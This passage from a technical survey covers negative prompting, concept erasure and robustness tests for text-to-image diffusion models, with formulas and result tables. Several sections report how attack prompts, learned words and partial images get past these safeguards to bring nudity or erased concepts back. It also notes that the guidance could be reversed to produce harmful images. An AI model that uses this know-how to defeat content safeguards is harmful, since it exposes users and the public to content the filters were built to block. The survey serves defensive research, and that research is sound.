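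The evidence for text prompts is weaker. The researchers tested Stable Diffusion 2 on five prompts that tend to produce certain objects without naming them. For an English breakfast, they compared a related negative prompt ("egg, sausage") with an unrelated one ("the view of a skyline"). A good method should change the image only when the negative prompt is related. The difference between the two changes, measured with CLIP and averaged over the prompts, was 0.052 for DNG and 0.012 for a fixed negative prompt. But the researchers tuned DNG separately for each prompt and did not use an object detector to check whether the unwanted objects were gone.

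Choi and colleagues object that the estimate suits fixed classes better than open-ended text. In CIFAR-10, "not an airplane" means one of the nine other classes, but "not nudity" has no single well-defined alternative, so the probability tends to stay at moderate values that give little guidance. The odds also become very sensitive to small errors when the probability is close to 1. In their test with 30 participants, a negative prompt against Van Gogh's style should have left the styles of four other painters unchanged. Participants recognized those styles in 80 percent of images without a negative prompt, 82 percent with a fixed one and 72 percent with DNG. DNG therefore did not reliably switch off for unrelated styles in this test, although it suppressed Van Gogh's style more than the fixed prompt did (30 percent recognized, compared with 38 percent).

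Concept Removal Guidance (CRG) treats the concept as present when the prompt's prediction is closer to the negative prediction than to the unconditional one, so it doesn't need to estimate a probability. CRG adds up this comparison over the sampling steps. When the total passes a threshold, it calculates the smallest subtraction that would bring the total back down, and in practice applies a multiple of that amount. In the Van Gogh test, participants recognized his style in 26 percent of CRG's images and the other painters' styles in 82 percent.

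### When a negative prompt takes effect

The timing of the subtraction matters as well as its strength. *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* (Ban, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gave the first detailed account of this timing, using Stable Diffusion 2 with 30 sampling steps. The study used the model's cross-attention maps, which show how strongly each word of a text affects each part of the image. In one example, when the prompt was for a woman with glasses, the maps linked the word "glasses" to her face within the first four steps. When "glasses" was in the negative prompt instead, the link appeared only at step 8.

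To measure this delay, the researchers divided the attention strength of the negative word by that of the most closely related word in the prompt, such as "woman" for "glasses". They used ten pairs of prompts and ten random seeds. For nouns the ratio peaked at step 5, and for adjectives it leveled off around step 10. They attribute the delay to the model computing the positive and negative predictions separately from the same noisy image, so attention for "glasses" can focus on the woman's face only after the face has begun to form.

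Ban and colleagues propose that the negative prompt removes an object by predicting the same object in the same place as the positive prompt, so that the subtraction cancels the two predictions. In one successful removal, the negative prompt's attention reached a potted plant between steps 4 and 7. In a failed one, it did not reach the right corner of the image until step 8, when the object was almost complete.

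Using a negative prompt only at the start of sampling can add the object it names to the image. In two examples, the original image did not contain the object, but the object appeared when the researchers applied the negative prompt in a few early steps and then dropped it. A portrait generated with "glasses" as the negative prompt for the first three steps had glasses.

They explain this result with two effects. First, subtracting a tower's features from a plain background leaves a tower-shaped pattern, much as adding them would. Second, the model's knowledge of real images pulls this pattern toward a proper tower. The negative prompt counteracts this pull while it is active, so the tower forms once it stops. To test the first effect, they measured the component of the prompt's noise prediction in the direction of the negative prompt's, using five prompt pairs and ten seeds. This component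 was larger when the negative prompt was active.

For the second part, they found that noise predictions at consecutive steps had a cosine similarity of up to 99.5 percent during the first 25 steps. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a noise prediction consists largely of the noise already in the image, which may change little between steps whatever the prompt. They also don't report how often unwanted objects appear in this way, so the examples show only that it can happen. *VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation* (2025) deliberately uses the same effect to push images toward unusual designs.

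This delay suggests starting the subtraction later. In one example, removing an object took about 10 steps of subtraction when Ban and colleagues started the negative prompt at step 1, but only about 4 when they started at step 6. Starting after step 11 no longer removed it. They therefore chose steps 5 to 15 and tested this window on 1,000 prompts from each of six datasets, with five seeds per prompt and GPT-4V as the judge. The negative prompt removed the object in 63 percent of cases when active throughout and in 54 percent when limited to the window. (The paper's caption assigns these figures the other way around, but the ratio it reports fits only this reading.) However, GPT-4V judged the image from the shorter window closer to the original 83 percent of the time. This trade may be acceptable to someone editing a picture, but it makes a safety filter worse because the filter would miss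 more objects.

### When the prompt asks for the unwanted concept

Subtraction is weakest when the prompt itself calls for the concept. The standard rule can be rearranged as

ε_guided − ε(x_t, c₋) = w · [ε(x_t, c) − ε(x_t, c₋)]

The left side is the push away from the negative prompt's prediction, and its size is w times the gap between the two predictions. If a user enters "a guitar" as both the prompt and the negative prompt, the gap is zero, so the sampler follows the prediction for "a guitar" and draws one. Jain, Shibuya and colleagues call this guidance collapse in *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024).

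Attackers can nearly recreate this situation with prompts that evoke a concept in the model without naming it. Many of these prompts look like strings of random words, so a filter for forbidden words may miss them. Jain and colleagues measured the gap during sampling for one published set of attack prompts and for ordinary prompts, with nudity as the concept to suppress. The gap was below 1.0 with a probability of 0.39 for the attack prompts and 0.10 for the ordinary ones. The gap therefore shrinks by varying amounts, and most attack prompts do not reduce it to zero.

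Raising w does not solve the problem. If the gap is close to zero, a larger w cannot restore the push, and if some gap remains, it amplifies whatever the attack prompt still contributes. Across three sets of 95 attack prompts, the average share that produced nudity rose from 27 percent at w = 7.5 to 50 percent at w = 20. FID on ordinary COCO captions worsened from 18.3 to 25.3.

Using the unconditional prediction as the anchor changes the result when the prompt's prediction equals the negative prediction. In the three-pixel example, suppose an attack prompt produces exactly the prediction for the unwanted concept, (0.5, 0.1, 0.8). The standard rule then returns that same prediction at every w, while the anchored rule returns the unconditional prediction, (0.4, 0.2, 0.4).

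The full method, TraSCE, adds a second change. When the prompt and negative predictions are already close, it nudges the noisy image to bring them even closer. This deliberately completes the collapse, so the attack prompt loses its remaining influence and the unconditional prediction takes over. The nudge fades quickly as the gap between the two predictions grows, so it barely affects ordinary prompts. The table gives the average attack success over the same three sets, with Stable Diffusion 1.4.

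| Method | Attacks that succeed | FID |
|---|---|---|
| No negative prompt | 88.8% | 16.7 |
| Standard rule | 27.0% | 18.3 |
| Standard rule with nudge | 11.7% | 18.5 |
| Unconditional anchor | 8.8% | 18.6 |
| Unconditional anchor with nudge | 1.8% | 17.4 |

Changing the anchor alone removes about two thirds of the successful attacks that remain under the standard rule and barely changes FID. In FLUX.1-dev, a newer generator with a different architecture, TraSCE reduced the average attack success rate from 82 to 7 percent. It was less effective against violence, where attack success fell from 95 percent under the standard rule to 50 percent with TraSCE, though the researchers caution that automatic detectors judge violence unreliably.

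The method has drawbacks that FID on everyday captions does not measure. Generating an image took 14.3 seconds instead of 5.5, mostly because of the nudge. Attack prompts with no clear meaning could produce incoherent images. In a test with ten kinds of object, a classifier found the object named in the negative prompt in 0.06 percent of images, compared with 19 percent for the standard rule. But when the prompt asked for one of the other nine objects, the classifier recognized it in 56 percent of images, down from 78 percent without a negative prompt. The standard rule lowered recognition about as much (to 57 percent), as the one-pixel example would suggest, because subtraction continues even when the unwanted object is absent.

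The unconditional prediction is also only neutral toward the concept, because it averages over all kinds of images, including those that show it. If a fifth of a model's unconditional images showed the concept, falling back entirely on the unconditional prediction would still produce it a fifth of the time.

Choi and colleagues compared several of these methods on the same attack prompts and got much less favorable results for TraSCE. They computed FID against the original model's images for 1,000 COCO captions, so a lower FID means less interference with ordinary prompts.

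| Method | Success, 95 prompts | Success, 151 prompts | Success, 1,000 prompts | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 85.4% | 94.9% | – |
| Fixed negative prompt | 21.1% | 33.8% | 45.3% | 51.7 |
| DNG | 22.1% | 22.5% | 13.9% | 56.0 |
| TraSCE | 16.8% | 29.1% | 49.0% | 57.1 |
| CRG | 1.1% | 2.6% | 16.4% | 36.1 |

On the same three sets, Jain and colleagues had reported 2.1, 4.0 and 16.6 percent for TraSCE. Choi and colleagues used a stricter standard for calling an image nude, which should lower their rates, so the detection threshold does not explain the difference. The sampler explains part of it. When Choi and colleagues used a deterministic sampler, their rate for TraSCE fell to 13.9 percent on the 151 prompts but rose to 55.4 percent on the 1,000 prompts. The two teams also used different negative prompts. In each team's tests, its own method was the best or nearly the best of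 the sampling methods, so the ranking needs an independent comparison. CRG's low FID supports the idea that subtraction does less harm to ordinary images if it switches off when the concept is absent. DNG is also designed to switch off in that case, but its FID was slightly worse than the fixed negative prompt's.

### Subtracting only where the concept appears

Subtraction usually changes the whole image, even if the unwanted content would occupy only a small part of it. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, proposed an early way to limit it. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) works on each value of the model's compressed image separately:

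ε_guided = ε(x_t) + w · [ε(x_t, c) − ε(x_t) − μ · (ε(x_t, c₋) − ε(x_t))]

For each value, μ is zero if the prompt's prediction exceeds the concept's by at least a threshold. Otherwise, μ grows with the distance between the two predictions, up to a maximum of 1. In the three-pixel example, with a threshold of 0.01 and μ equal to 1 wherever it isn't zero, the result is (1.0, −0.1, −0.8). The first pixel keeps the full effect of the prompt, which both simpler rules weakened. If μ is 1 everywhere, the formula reduces to the unconditional anchor.

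SLD can also start after some steps, so that the composition forms first, and it builds up momentum where it keeps pushing in the same direction. Its four settings range from weak, which starts after 15 steps, to maximum, which starts immediately and has a threshold high enough to include almost every value. The negative text lists twenty terms, such as "hate", "nudity" and "weapons".

The evaluation of SLD used 4,703 user-written Stable Diffusion prompts that were likely to produce inappropriate images, with ten images generated per prompt. Two classifiers labeled the images. FID was computed on images generated from 30,000 COCO captions.

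| Setting | Inappropriate images | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 39% | 14.4 |
| Negative prompt | 18% | not reported |
| SLD, weak | 29% | 15.8 |
| SLD, medium | 19% | 16.9 |
| SLD, strong | 13% | 18.3 |
| SLD, maximum | 9% | 18.8 |

More suppression comes with a worse FID at every setting. Only the two strongest settings suppress more than a plain negative prompt, and the maximum setting removes most of the restraint that distinguishes SLD from negative prompting. Schramowski and colleagues estimate that the classifiers wrongly flag about 9 percent of harmless images, so the true rate of harmful images at the maximum setting may be much lower. They also report that people rated about 63 percent of SLD's images as equal to or better than the originals. They conclude that users slightly preferred SLD's images, but the figure counts ties in SLD's favor, so it doesn't establish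 a preference.

These were prompts from ordinary users. On the three sets of attack prompts used to test TraSCE, Jain and colleagues report that 23 to 42 percent of attacks succeeded against SLD's maximum setting and 88 to 93 percent against its medium setting. Choi and colleagues found that 69 to 80 percent of attacks from the same sets succeeded against the maximum setting. Jain and colleagues also measured a much larger loss of quality at the maximum setting, with FID rising from 16.7 to 28.8.

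Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, argue that using one broad negative prompt is part of the problem. "Sexual content" covers several different things, so a single prediction for all of them gives an imprecise direction. Weak guidance away from it leaves the content in place, while stronger guidance distorts harmless parts of the image. Their method, Example-Based Spatial Guidance (EBSG), divides each concept into narrower families, each with keywords, example images and a safe alternative, such as "clothed person" for "naked body".

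The method decides separately when, where and how to intervene. It compares the direction in which the prompt shifts the unconditional prediction with the direction in which the broad concept shifts it. When the cosine similarity of the two passes a threshold, guidance switches on and stays on. The method then uses the model's attention to find the parts of the image that match each family's keywords or example images, and assigns each location to the family that matches best. The example images help with metaphorical prompts, which can lead to a recognizable scene without any suspicious words. Within each region, the sampler adds

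strength · [ε(x_t, safe alternative) − ε(x_t, unwanted family)]

to the ordinary guided prediction. The region is therefore pushed toward specific replacement content as well as away from the unwanted content, which leaves less to chance than subtraction alone. The price is more computation, since each family needs two additional predictions, and someone has to choose the families and their replacements.

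Kil and colleagues report that their method suppresses nudity and other harmful content better than every other method they tested that leaves the model's weights unchanged. They also question the field's use of yes-or-no detectors to measure success, because they found that these detectors often classify meaningless noise as safe. A method that ruins the image can therefore get an excellent score. They instead use a vision-language model to sort images into four groups, one of which is for images that no longer relate to the prompt. The attack success rates above come from yes-or-no detectors, which may have classified some ruined images as successful defenses.

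*Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) subtracts only the part of the negative signal that is orthogonal to the positive prompt's signal, which preserves content the two prompts share. It works in the model's attention layers instead of on the noise prediction because few-step models such as FLUX-schnell can have the opposite problem to guidance collapse, where the positive and negative predictions differ so much that ordinary negative prompts work poorly.

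### What remains in the weights

None of these methods changes the weights, so the model can still produce the concept as easily as before. Anyone who runs the model on their own computer can restore the original behavior by leaving the negative prompt empty. Jain and colleagues present this reversibility as an advantage for operators, who can add or drop forbidden concepts at any time. Their tests accordingly assume an attacker who can send prompts but cannot access the weights.

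The methods also work only if the model has learned the concept, such as nudity, because otherwise the sampler has no useful prediction to subtract. For this reason, Schramowski and colleagues advise against removing all inappropriate images from the training data. They add that someone could reverse their guidance to build a generator of mostly inappropriate images.

Their results also show why clean outputs are poor evidence that a concept has been removed. Stable Diffusion 2.0's developers filtered sexual content out of its training images, but its text encoder was trained on unfiltered data. When the researchers prompted it for bodies from different countries, it still produced the biased nude images more often than version 1.4 did with SLD, even though version 1.4 was trained on unfiltered images. Combining the filtered model with SLD worked best.

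## Concept erasure: subtraction written into the weights

A provider that releases a model for others to run cannot make them use a negative prompt or keep a filter on. The first version of Stable Diffusion came with a filter for explicit images, which users could easily disable because the code and weights were public. Retraining on filtered images is harder to undo but takes a lot of computation. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) report in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* that it took 150,000 GPU-hours for Stable Diffusion 2.0. On the 4,703 prompts used to evaluate Safe Latent Diffusion, version 2.0 still generated 417 images with exposed body parts, compared with 796 for version 1.4.

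Concept erasure is a cheaper alternative that edits the weights of a trained model. The provider can then release only the edited version, though this achieves little if the original weights are already public. Some methods change the link from words to the concept, so that the prompt "Van Gogh" no longer produces his style. This suppresses the concept without removing it from the model. Other methods try to reduce the model's ability to draw the concept at all.

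### Training toward the opposite prediction

The method in that paper, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), aims at the distribution p(x) / p(c | x)^η, which makes an image less likely the more strongly it shows the concept c. By Bayes' rule, this corresponds to the noise prediction

ε(x_t) − η · [ε(x_t, c) − ε(x_t)]

which is the CFG formula with w = −η. ESD trains the model to output this prediction whenever the prompt names the concept, by minimizing the average of

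‖ε_new(x_t, c) − (ε(x_t) − η · [ε(x_t, c) − ε(x_t)])‖²

Here ε is a frozen copy of the original model and ε_new is the model being edited. At each training step, the edited model partly denoises an image of the concept, the frozen copy makes its two predictions for that image, and training moves the edited model's prediction toward the target. This takes 1,000 steps and needs only the concept's name, not training images.

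In the three-pixel example from the first section, the model predicted noise of (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) without the prompt and (0.6, 0.0, 0.4) with it. With η = 1, ESD trains the model to predict (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) for this prompt. If the unconditional prediction has not changed, ordinary guidance at w = 3 then gives (−0.2, 0.8, 0.4), while the original model gives (1.0, −0.4, 0.4). Raising the guidance scale to get more of the concept therefore pushes the image further away from it.

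This target has the same weakness as a negative prompt, because it specifies what to avoid but not what to draw. *All but One* (2023) notes that ESD tends to turn erased concepts into completely unrelated ones. A related method, safe self-distillation (SDD), trains toward the unconditional prediction instead, which amounts to setting η = 0.

ESD's effect depends on which weights it trains. A prompt enters the network through the cross-attention layers, where one matrix turns each word's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it) into a key and another turns it into a value. The key determines which parts of the image respond to the word, and the value determines what the word contributes to them. ESD-x trains only these layers, so it mainly changes the link from words to the concept. ESD-u trains all the other layers, which help draw the concept even when the prompt does not mention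 it.

ESD-x removes Van Gogh's style when the prompt names him and mostly leaves other artists alone, while ESD-u also strips features of his style from their pictures. Gandikota and colleagues therefore recommend ESD-x for artists and ESD-u for nudity, which often appears without being requested. In a study, 13 participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that a given artist had made an image. The average was 3.21 for the original model's imitations, 2.22 with a negative prompt and 1.12 after ESD-x.

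Raising η removes more nudity but does increasing damage elsewhere. The table shows results for ESD-u. The unedited model's FID was 14.5.

| η | Reduction in nudity | Loss of accuracy on ordinary objects | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% | 13.7 |
| 3 | 88% | 14% | 17.3 |
| 10 | 92% | 34% | not reported |

Erasing nudity may not require ESD-u. *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) reports that SDD reduced nudity significantly more than ESD-x, although both train only the cross-attention layers. The paper suggests that ESD-x did worse because of its negatively guided target, not because of the choice of layers.

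### Rewriting what a word contributes

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) changes the key and value matrices by solving an equation instead of training. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, start with a list E of concepts to erase, each with a replacement, and a list P of concepts to preserve. For each matrix W_old, they look for the new matrix W that minimizes

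Σ_E ‖W c_i − W_old c_i*‖² + Σ_P ‖W c_j − W_old c_j‖²

where c_i is the embedding of an erased concept, c_i* that of its replacement and c_j that of a preserved concept. The first sum makes the erased concept produce the replacement's keys and values, and the second keeps the preserved concepts' keys and values as they were. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution:

W = (Σ_E W_old c_i* c_iᵀ + Σ_P W_old c_j c_jᵀ) · (Σ_E c_i c_iᵀ + Σ_P c_j c_jᵀ)⁻¹

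The edit takes less than a minute. For an artist the replacement might be "art", and for nudity it is the empty prompt.

A made-up example shows how such an edit can affect other concepts. Suppose embeddings have two numbers and the matrix has one row, (10, 2). The artist to erase has the embedding (1, 0), "art" has (0, 1), and a related artist has (0.8, 0.6). Solving the equation gives these outputs:

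| Edit | Erased artist | "Art" | Related artist |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2 | 9.2 |
| Preserve "art" | 2 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Preserve "art" and the related artist | 4.6 | 3.9 | 6.0 |

If the edit preserves only "art", it erases the first artist completely but also removes most of what made the related artist distinctive, because the two artists' embeddings overlap. If it also preserves the related artist, it can't fully erase the first artist or fully preserve the related one. Real embeddings have many more dimensions, which leaves more room to satisfy both goals.

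UCE changes only how words map to the concept. *TRACE* (Carter, 2025) proves that if a word's keys and values equal those of its replacement in every layer, the edited model treats a prompt containing that word exactly as the original model treats the same prompt with the replacement, so the rest of the network can stay unchanged. The proof treats each word separately, but text encoders mix information between words, so traces of the erased concept can remain in the embeddings of neighboring words.

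UCE erased single objects better than ESD-u. On average over ten objects, a classifier recognized the erased object in 2.6 percent of images after UCE and 12.6 percent after ESD-u, compared with 78.2 percent before erasure. Its accuracy on the other nine objects was 79.8 percent after UCE and 63.2 percent after ESD-u. ESD-u failed on some objects. It removed the crosses from churches, but the classifier still recognized a church in 54 percent of images. ESD-u worked better on nudity, reducing it by 64 percent, compared with 49 percent for UCE. This fits the difference in which weights they change, since many of the test prompts do not mention nudity.

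### Making the concept itself less likely

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. Given images of the unwanted concept, it changes the weights θ to increase the usual squared error, ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, c)‖², which makes such images less likely under the model. The error has no upper limit, so the objective does not specify when to stop or what to draw instead, and increasing it can also damage features that other concepts need. This may explain the broad loss of accuracy that Lu and colleagues measured after gradient ascent. They call this kind of erasure "destruction-based removal", which targets the model's ability to draw the concept, as opposed to "guidance-based avoidance", which steers the model away from a concept it can still draw.

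Task vectors apply subtraction to the weights themselves. In *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors* (2024), the first step is to fine-tune the model to be better at the unwanted concept. The difference between the new and old weights is the task vector, and the edit subtracts a multiple of it from the original weights:

θ_new = θ − α · (θ_tuned − θ)

If fine-tuning moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.56, then subtracting that change with α = 1 sets the weight to 0.44. The subtraction has the same form as guidance with a negative scale, but it changes the weights once instead of acting at every sampling step. Like gradient ascent, it is meant to make the model worse at the concept however a prompt describes it.

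STEREO searches for inputs that make an edited model generate the erased concept again, then trains the model against them. It still works on the link between inputs and the concept, but it covers many more inputs than the concept's name. According to *SuMa* (2025), STEREO withstands an attack that defeats several other methods, but somewhat reduces image quality.

### Choosing what takes the concept's place

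Methods that redirect a concept often use the same replacement for every concept, such as an empty prompt or "a photo". Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested how the choice of replacement affects other concepts in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*. They chose 25 concepts in five groups, such as dog breeds and vehicles, and generated 500 images of each concept before and after every edit.

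Redirecting "English springer" to the empty prompt removed the breed and made related dog breeds much harder to generate, but left most unrelated concepts unaffected. The exceptions were "bell cote" and "oboe", which the original model already drew unreliably and which got worse whichever concept was erased. Erasing one concept could also harm a second more than erasing the second harmed the first.

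Next, they compared different replacements for the same concept:

- A synonym caused the least damage but erased the concept least effectively.
- An unrelated concept caused about as much damage as the empty prompt.
- A broader category, such as "dog" for English springer, still harmed related concepts and made erasure slightly weaker.
- A close relative, such as another breed of spaniel, preserved other concepts best in all five groups.

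Their method, Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE), searches for a suitable replacement c_t while it edits the model. The edit minimizes the following loss for the erased concept c_e, while the search looks for the replacement that maximizes it:

‖ε_new(c_e) − ε(c_t)‖² + λ · ‖ε_new(c_t) − ε(c_t)‖²

Maximizing the first term rules out synonyms, whose predictions are already close to those of the erased concept. Maximizing the second finds a concept that the edit is disturbing, usually a closely related one. The edit then reduces that disturbance. To keep the search manageable, AGE limits it to mixtures of the 100 concepts whose embeddings are closest to that of the erased concept.

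The researchers tested AGE by erasing five of ten objects at once from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows the share of images in which a classifier's top prediction was the requested object. MACE is designed to erase many concepts.

| Method | Erased objects | Other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| ESD | 4.5% | 41.2% |
| UCE | 0.0% | 23.4% |
| MACE | 0.7% | 47.4% |
| AGE | 1.9% | 73.6% |

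UCE's poor result may be partly due to its settings. When its developers erased all ten objects together, the CLIP score on COCO captions fell only from 31.3 to 31.0. In Bui and colleagues' test, which used a different scale for the score, it fell from 26.4 to 21.4 after they erased only five. AGE's advantage was smaller on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where its accuracy on the other objects was 62 percent, compared with 54 percent for ESD.

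Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *SELECT* with a different method. As replacements, they looked for "sibling exclusive concepts", which belong to the same category as the target but lack its defining features. In a test with ten targets, siblings gave the best balance between erasing the target and preserving other concepts. Replacements that overlapped with the target left too much of it in place, while distant ones did the most damage to other concepts.

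SELECT chooses the replacement before editing begins. A language model generates siblings, and a second one checks how strongly each evokes words associated with the target. For "blood", those words include "red", "wound" and "stain", and a replacement that evokes them might bring blood back into the generated images. SELECT then picks the candidate that fits most naturally into ordinary prompts about the target, and adds other siblings to the list of concepts to preserve.

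The researchers combined SELECT with SPEED, which computes its edit directly, as UCE does. The table gives average recognition rates for nine targets, including cats, bananas and Spider-Man. The fixed replacements were terms such as "sky" and "ground".

| Replacement | Target | Synonyms | Close relatives | Random concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 45.9% | 49.5% | 91.4% | 94.6% |
| Fixed general term | 35.6% | 44.1% | 91.6% | 94.6% |
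| SELECT | 0.5% | 7.6% | 92.5% | 97.0% |

Most of the improvement is in suppression, because every replacement preserved close relatives well. The test changes the replacement and the preservation list together, so it does not show how much each contributes. The benefit also depends on the editing method. With SPEED, the recognition rate for erased celebrities was 24.2 percent using the replacement "a person" and 12.7 percent using SELECT. With MACE, SELECT lowered the rate from 2.5 to 1.6 percent but preserved other celebrities slightly less well.

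A close relative of the erased concept is a good replacement partly because it requires only a small change to the model. But a small change can also leave most of the model's ability to draw the erased concept intact. A model that draws a Clumber spaniel when prompted for an English springer has learned a new meaning for the name, and may still be able to draw the springer.

### Erasing many concepts at once

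Damage that is minor for one concept can add up over many. In the UCE study, Gandikota and colleagues took 1,000 artists, erased some of them and put the rest on the preservation list. They then measured quality on COCO captions:

| Artists erased | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.3 | 14.5 |
| 50 | 31.2 | 15.1 |
| 100 | 30.1 | 15.1 |
| 500 | 21.1 | 72.4 |
| 1,000 | 16.8 | 85.5 |

Image quality collapsed somewhere between 100 and 500 erased artists, even for prompts unrelated to art. The researchers suggest that the model needs a critical mass of artists to produce good images. But the preservation list also shrank as more artists were erased, which may have contributed.

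MACE trains a small add-on to the weights for each concept. The add-on weakens the attention between the concept's name and the part of the image where the concept appears, so it mainly changes the link from words to images. A least-squares step like UCE's then merges the add-ons. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that MACE can erase up to 100 concepts and that another method, EMCID, can make more than 1,000 edits at once.

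Erasing many members of a category can damage the category itself. Tu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*, show that as more celebrities are erased, Stable Diffusion gets worse at drawing "a person". Their method, SuPLoRA, groups concepts under a parent, such as macaws and bald eagles under "bird", and trains one add-on for each group. The add-on is a product of two small matrices, A and B, so a word with embedding h produces

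W h + A B h

SuPLoRA fixes B before training so that B h is close to zero for descriptions of the parent concept. Training changes only A, so the output for "bird" stays close to W h whatever A becomes. The final merging step is approximate, so it can weaken this protection.

Tu and colleagues erased 30 celebrities, 30 objects and four explicit concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 at once. They also tested 100 celebrities and 100 objects that the edits were supposed to leave unchanged. The first four columns of numbers give recognition rates, and the fifth counts the explicit content a detector found.

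| Method | Erased celebrities | Erased objects | Other celebrities | Other objects | Explicit content | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 1.7% | 15.4% | 3.4% | 52.5% | 399 | 21.0 |
| ESD-u | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 7.6% | 59 | 34.6 |
| UCE | 9.9% | 7.8% | 73.6% | 47.9% | 163 | 18.5 |
| MACE | 6.3% | 9.2% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 158 | 18.4 |
| SuPLoRA | 7.5% | 4.2% | 83.4% | 65.0% | 121 | 17.9 |

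ESD-u would look best if only erasure were measured, but it destroyed nearly everything related to the erased concepts. This is a harsh test of ESD, which was designed to erase single concepts. ESD-x lost almost all the other celebrities but kept about half of the other objects. This fits the finding that damage is concentrated among closely related concepts, since celebrities all share human facial features. SuPLoRA best balances erasure and preservation here, although MACE erased slightly more of the celebrities. SuPLoRA's advantage also depends on the erased concepts sharing parent concepts, as the researchers acknowledge.

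Providers may also receive erasure requests over time, and a later edit can interfere with an earlier one. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) studies this problem.

### Newer image generators

ESD and UCE were developed for early versions of Stable Diffusion, which bring in the prompt through separate cross-attention layers. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), UCE works with any model that has linear key and value matrices like the ones in these layers. Many newer generators process text and image together instead. Rectified-flow models such as Flux also predict a velocity, the direction from noise toward an image. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) found the published version of ESD incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3 because of a related difference in how that model samples images.

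The same subtraction can be applied to velocities. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes DVE, a training-free method that finds the direction in the velocity predictions from an unwanted concept to a safe one. EraseAnything, designed for Flux, edits the weights instead. It trains small add-ons to the matrices that process text, alternating between suppressing the target concept and preserving unrelated ones. It also shuffles the words of the training prompts so that erasure doesn't depend on where the concept's name appears. These add-ons act on how the model reads the prompt, so they mainly change the link from words to the concept. A successor, *EraseAnything++* (2026), balances the two goals by adjusting the direction of each weight update, and extends the method to video.

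Autoregressive image models require larger changes. In Janus-Pro, each token the language model generates stands for a small patch of the image, so there is no noise prediction to subtract from. In *EAR*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first tried applying ESD to randomly chosen patches. This damaged the images, and erasing "nudity" had no effect on prompts that said "naked".

Their own method, EAR, uses pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they contain the concept. The ideal target has the same form as ESD's, with the replacement prompt in place of the empty one:

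(output for the replacement) − η · [(output for the concept) − (output for the replacement)]

EAR's loss pulls the edited model's internal states for the concept toward the original model's states for the replacement. EAR sums this loss over a window of neighboring patches, because changing patches one at a time disrupts the image. It ignores windows where the loss is small, since they probably have little to do with the concept. The edit changes five layers of the language model itself, so it can't be confined to a separate text pathway, as UCE's edit is.

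| Erased concept | Detected before | Detected after | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 100% | 11% | 25.4 | 29.6 |
| Van Gogh's style | 100% | 8% | 25.4 | 32.3 |
| Nudity | 58% | 25% | 25.4 | 50.4 |

Nudity was the hardest concept to erase, and FID on ordinary captions nearly doubled. The test prompts for nudity used indirect and metaphorical language, while the prompts for the other two concepts named the concepts explicitly. The nudity training prompts were also lower in quality, because the researchers had not checked whether each pair produced the intended images.

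## Whether an erased concept is gone

An edited model that no longer draws a church on request may still be able to draw one. Lu and colleagues checked for this by giving edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 other kinds of input and counting how often the erased concept came back. They tested objects, including churches, golf balls and English springers, and the art styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol.

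If a concept was erased by guidance-based avoidance, the right input should bring it back. If it was erased by destruction-based removal, no input should restore it well, but the edit may also damage related concepts.

### What each probe supplies and how much returns

The probes differ in how much help they give the model:

- Textual Inversion supplies an artificial word, fitted to a hundred pictures of the concept.
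- UnlearnDiffAtk supplies an altered prompt, found by searching for text that makes the edited model draw the concept.
- Diffusion completion supplies an unfinished image. The unedited model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, and the edited model runs the rest.
- The noise-based probe supplies only extra random noise during sampling. It makes 24 images per prompt and keeps the one that CLIP rates closest to the concept.

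The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier found the erased concept. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy on concepts the edit should have left alone. RECE, the only method not described above, repeats closed-form edits like UCE's to block inputs that would regenerate the concept.

| Method | Ordinary prompt | Learned word | Altered prompt | Unfinished image, 5 steps | Unfinished image, 10 steps | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
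|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

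Prompting with a learned word brings the concept back in 71.2 percent of images after UCE, close to the unedited model's 78.0 percent with ordinary prompts. After gradient ascent, it does so in 0.6 percent. The methods that best resist the probes also do the most damage outside the erased concept.

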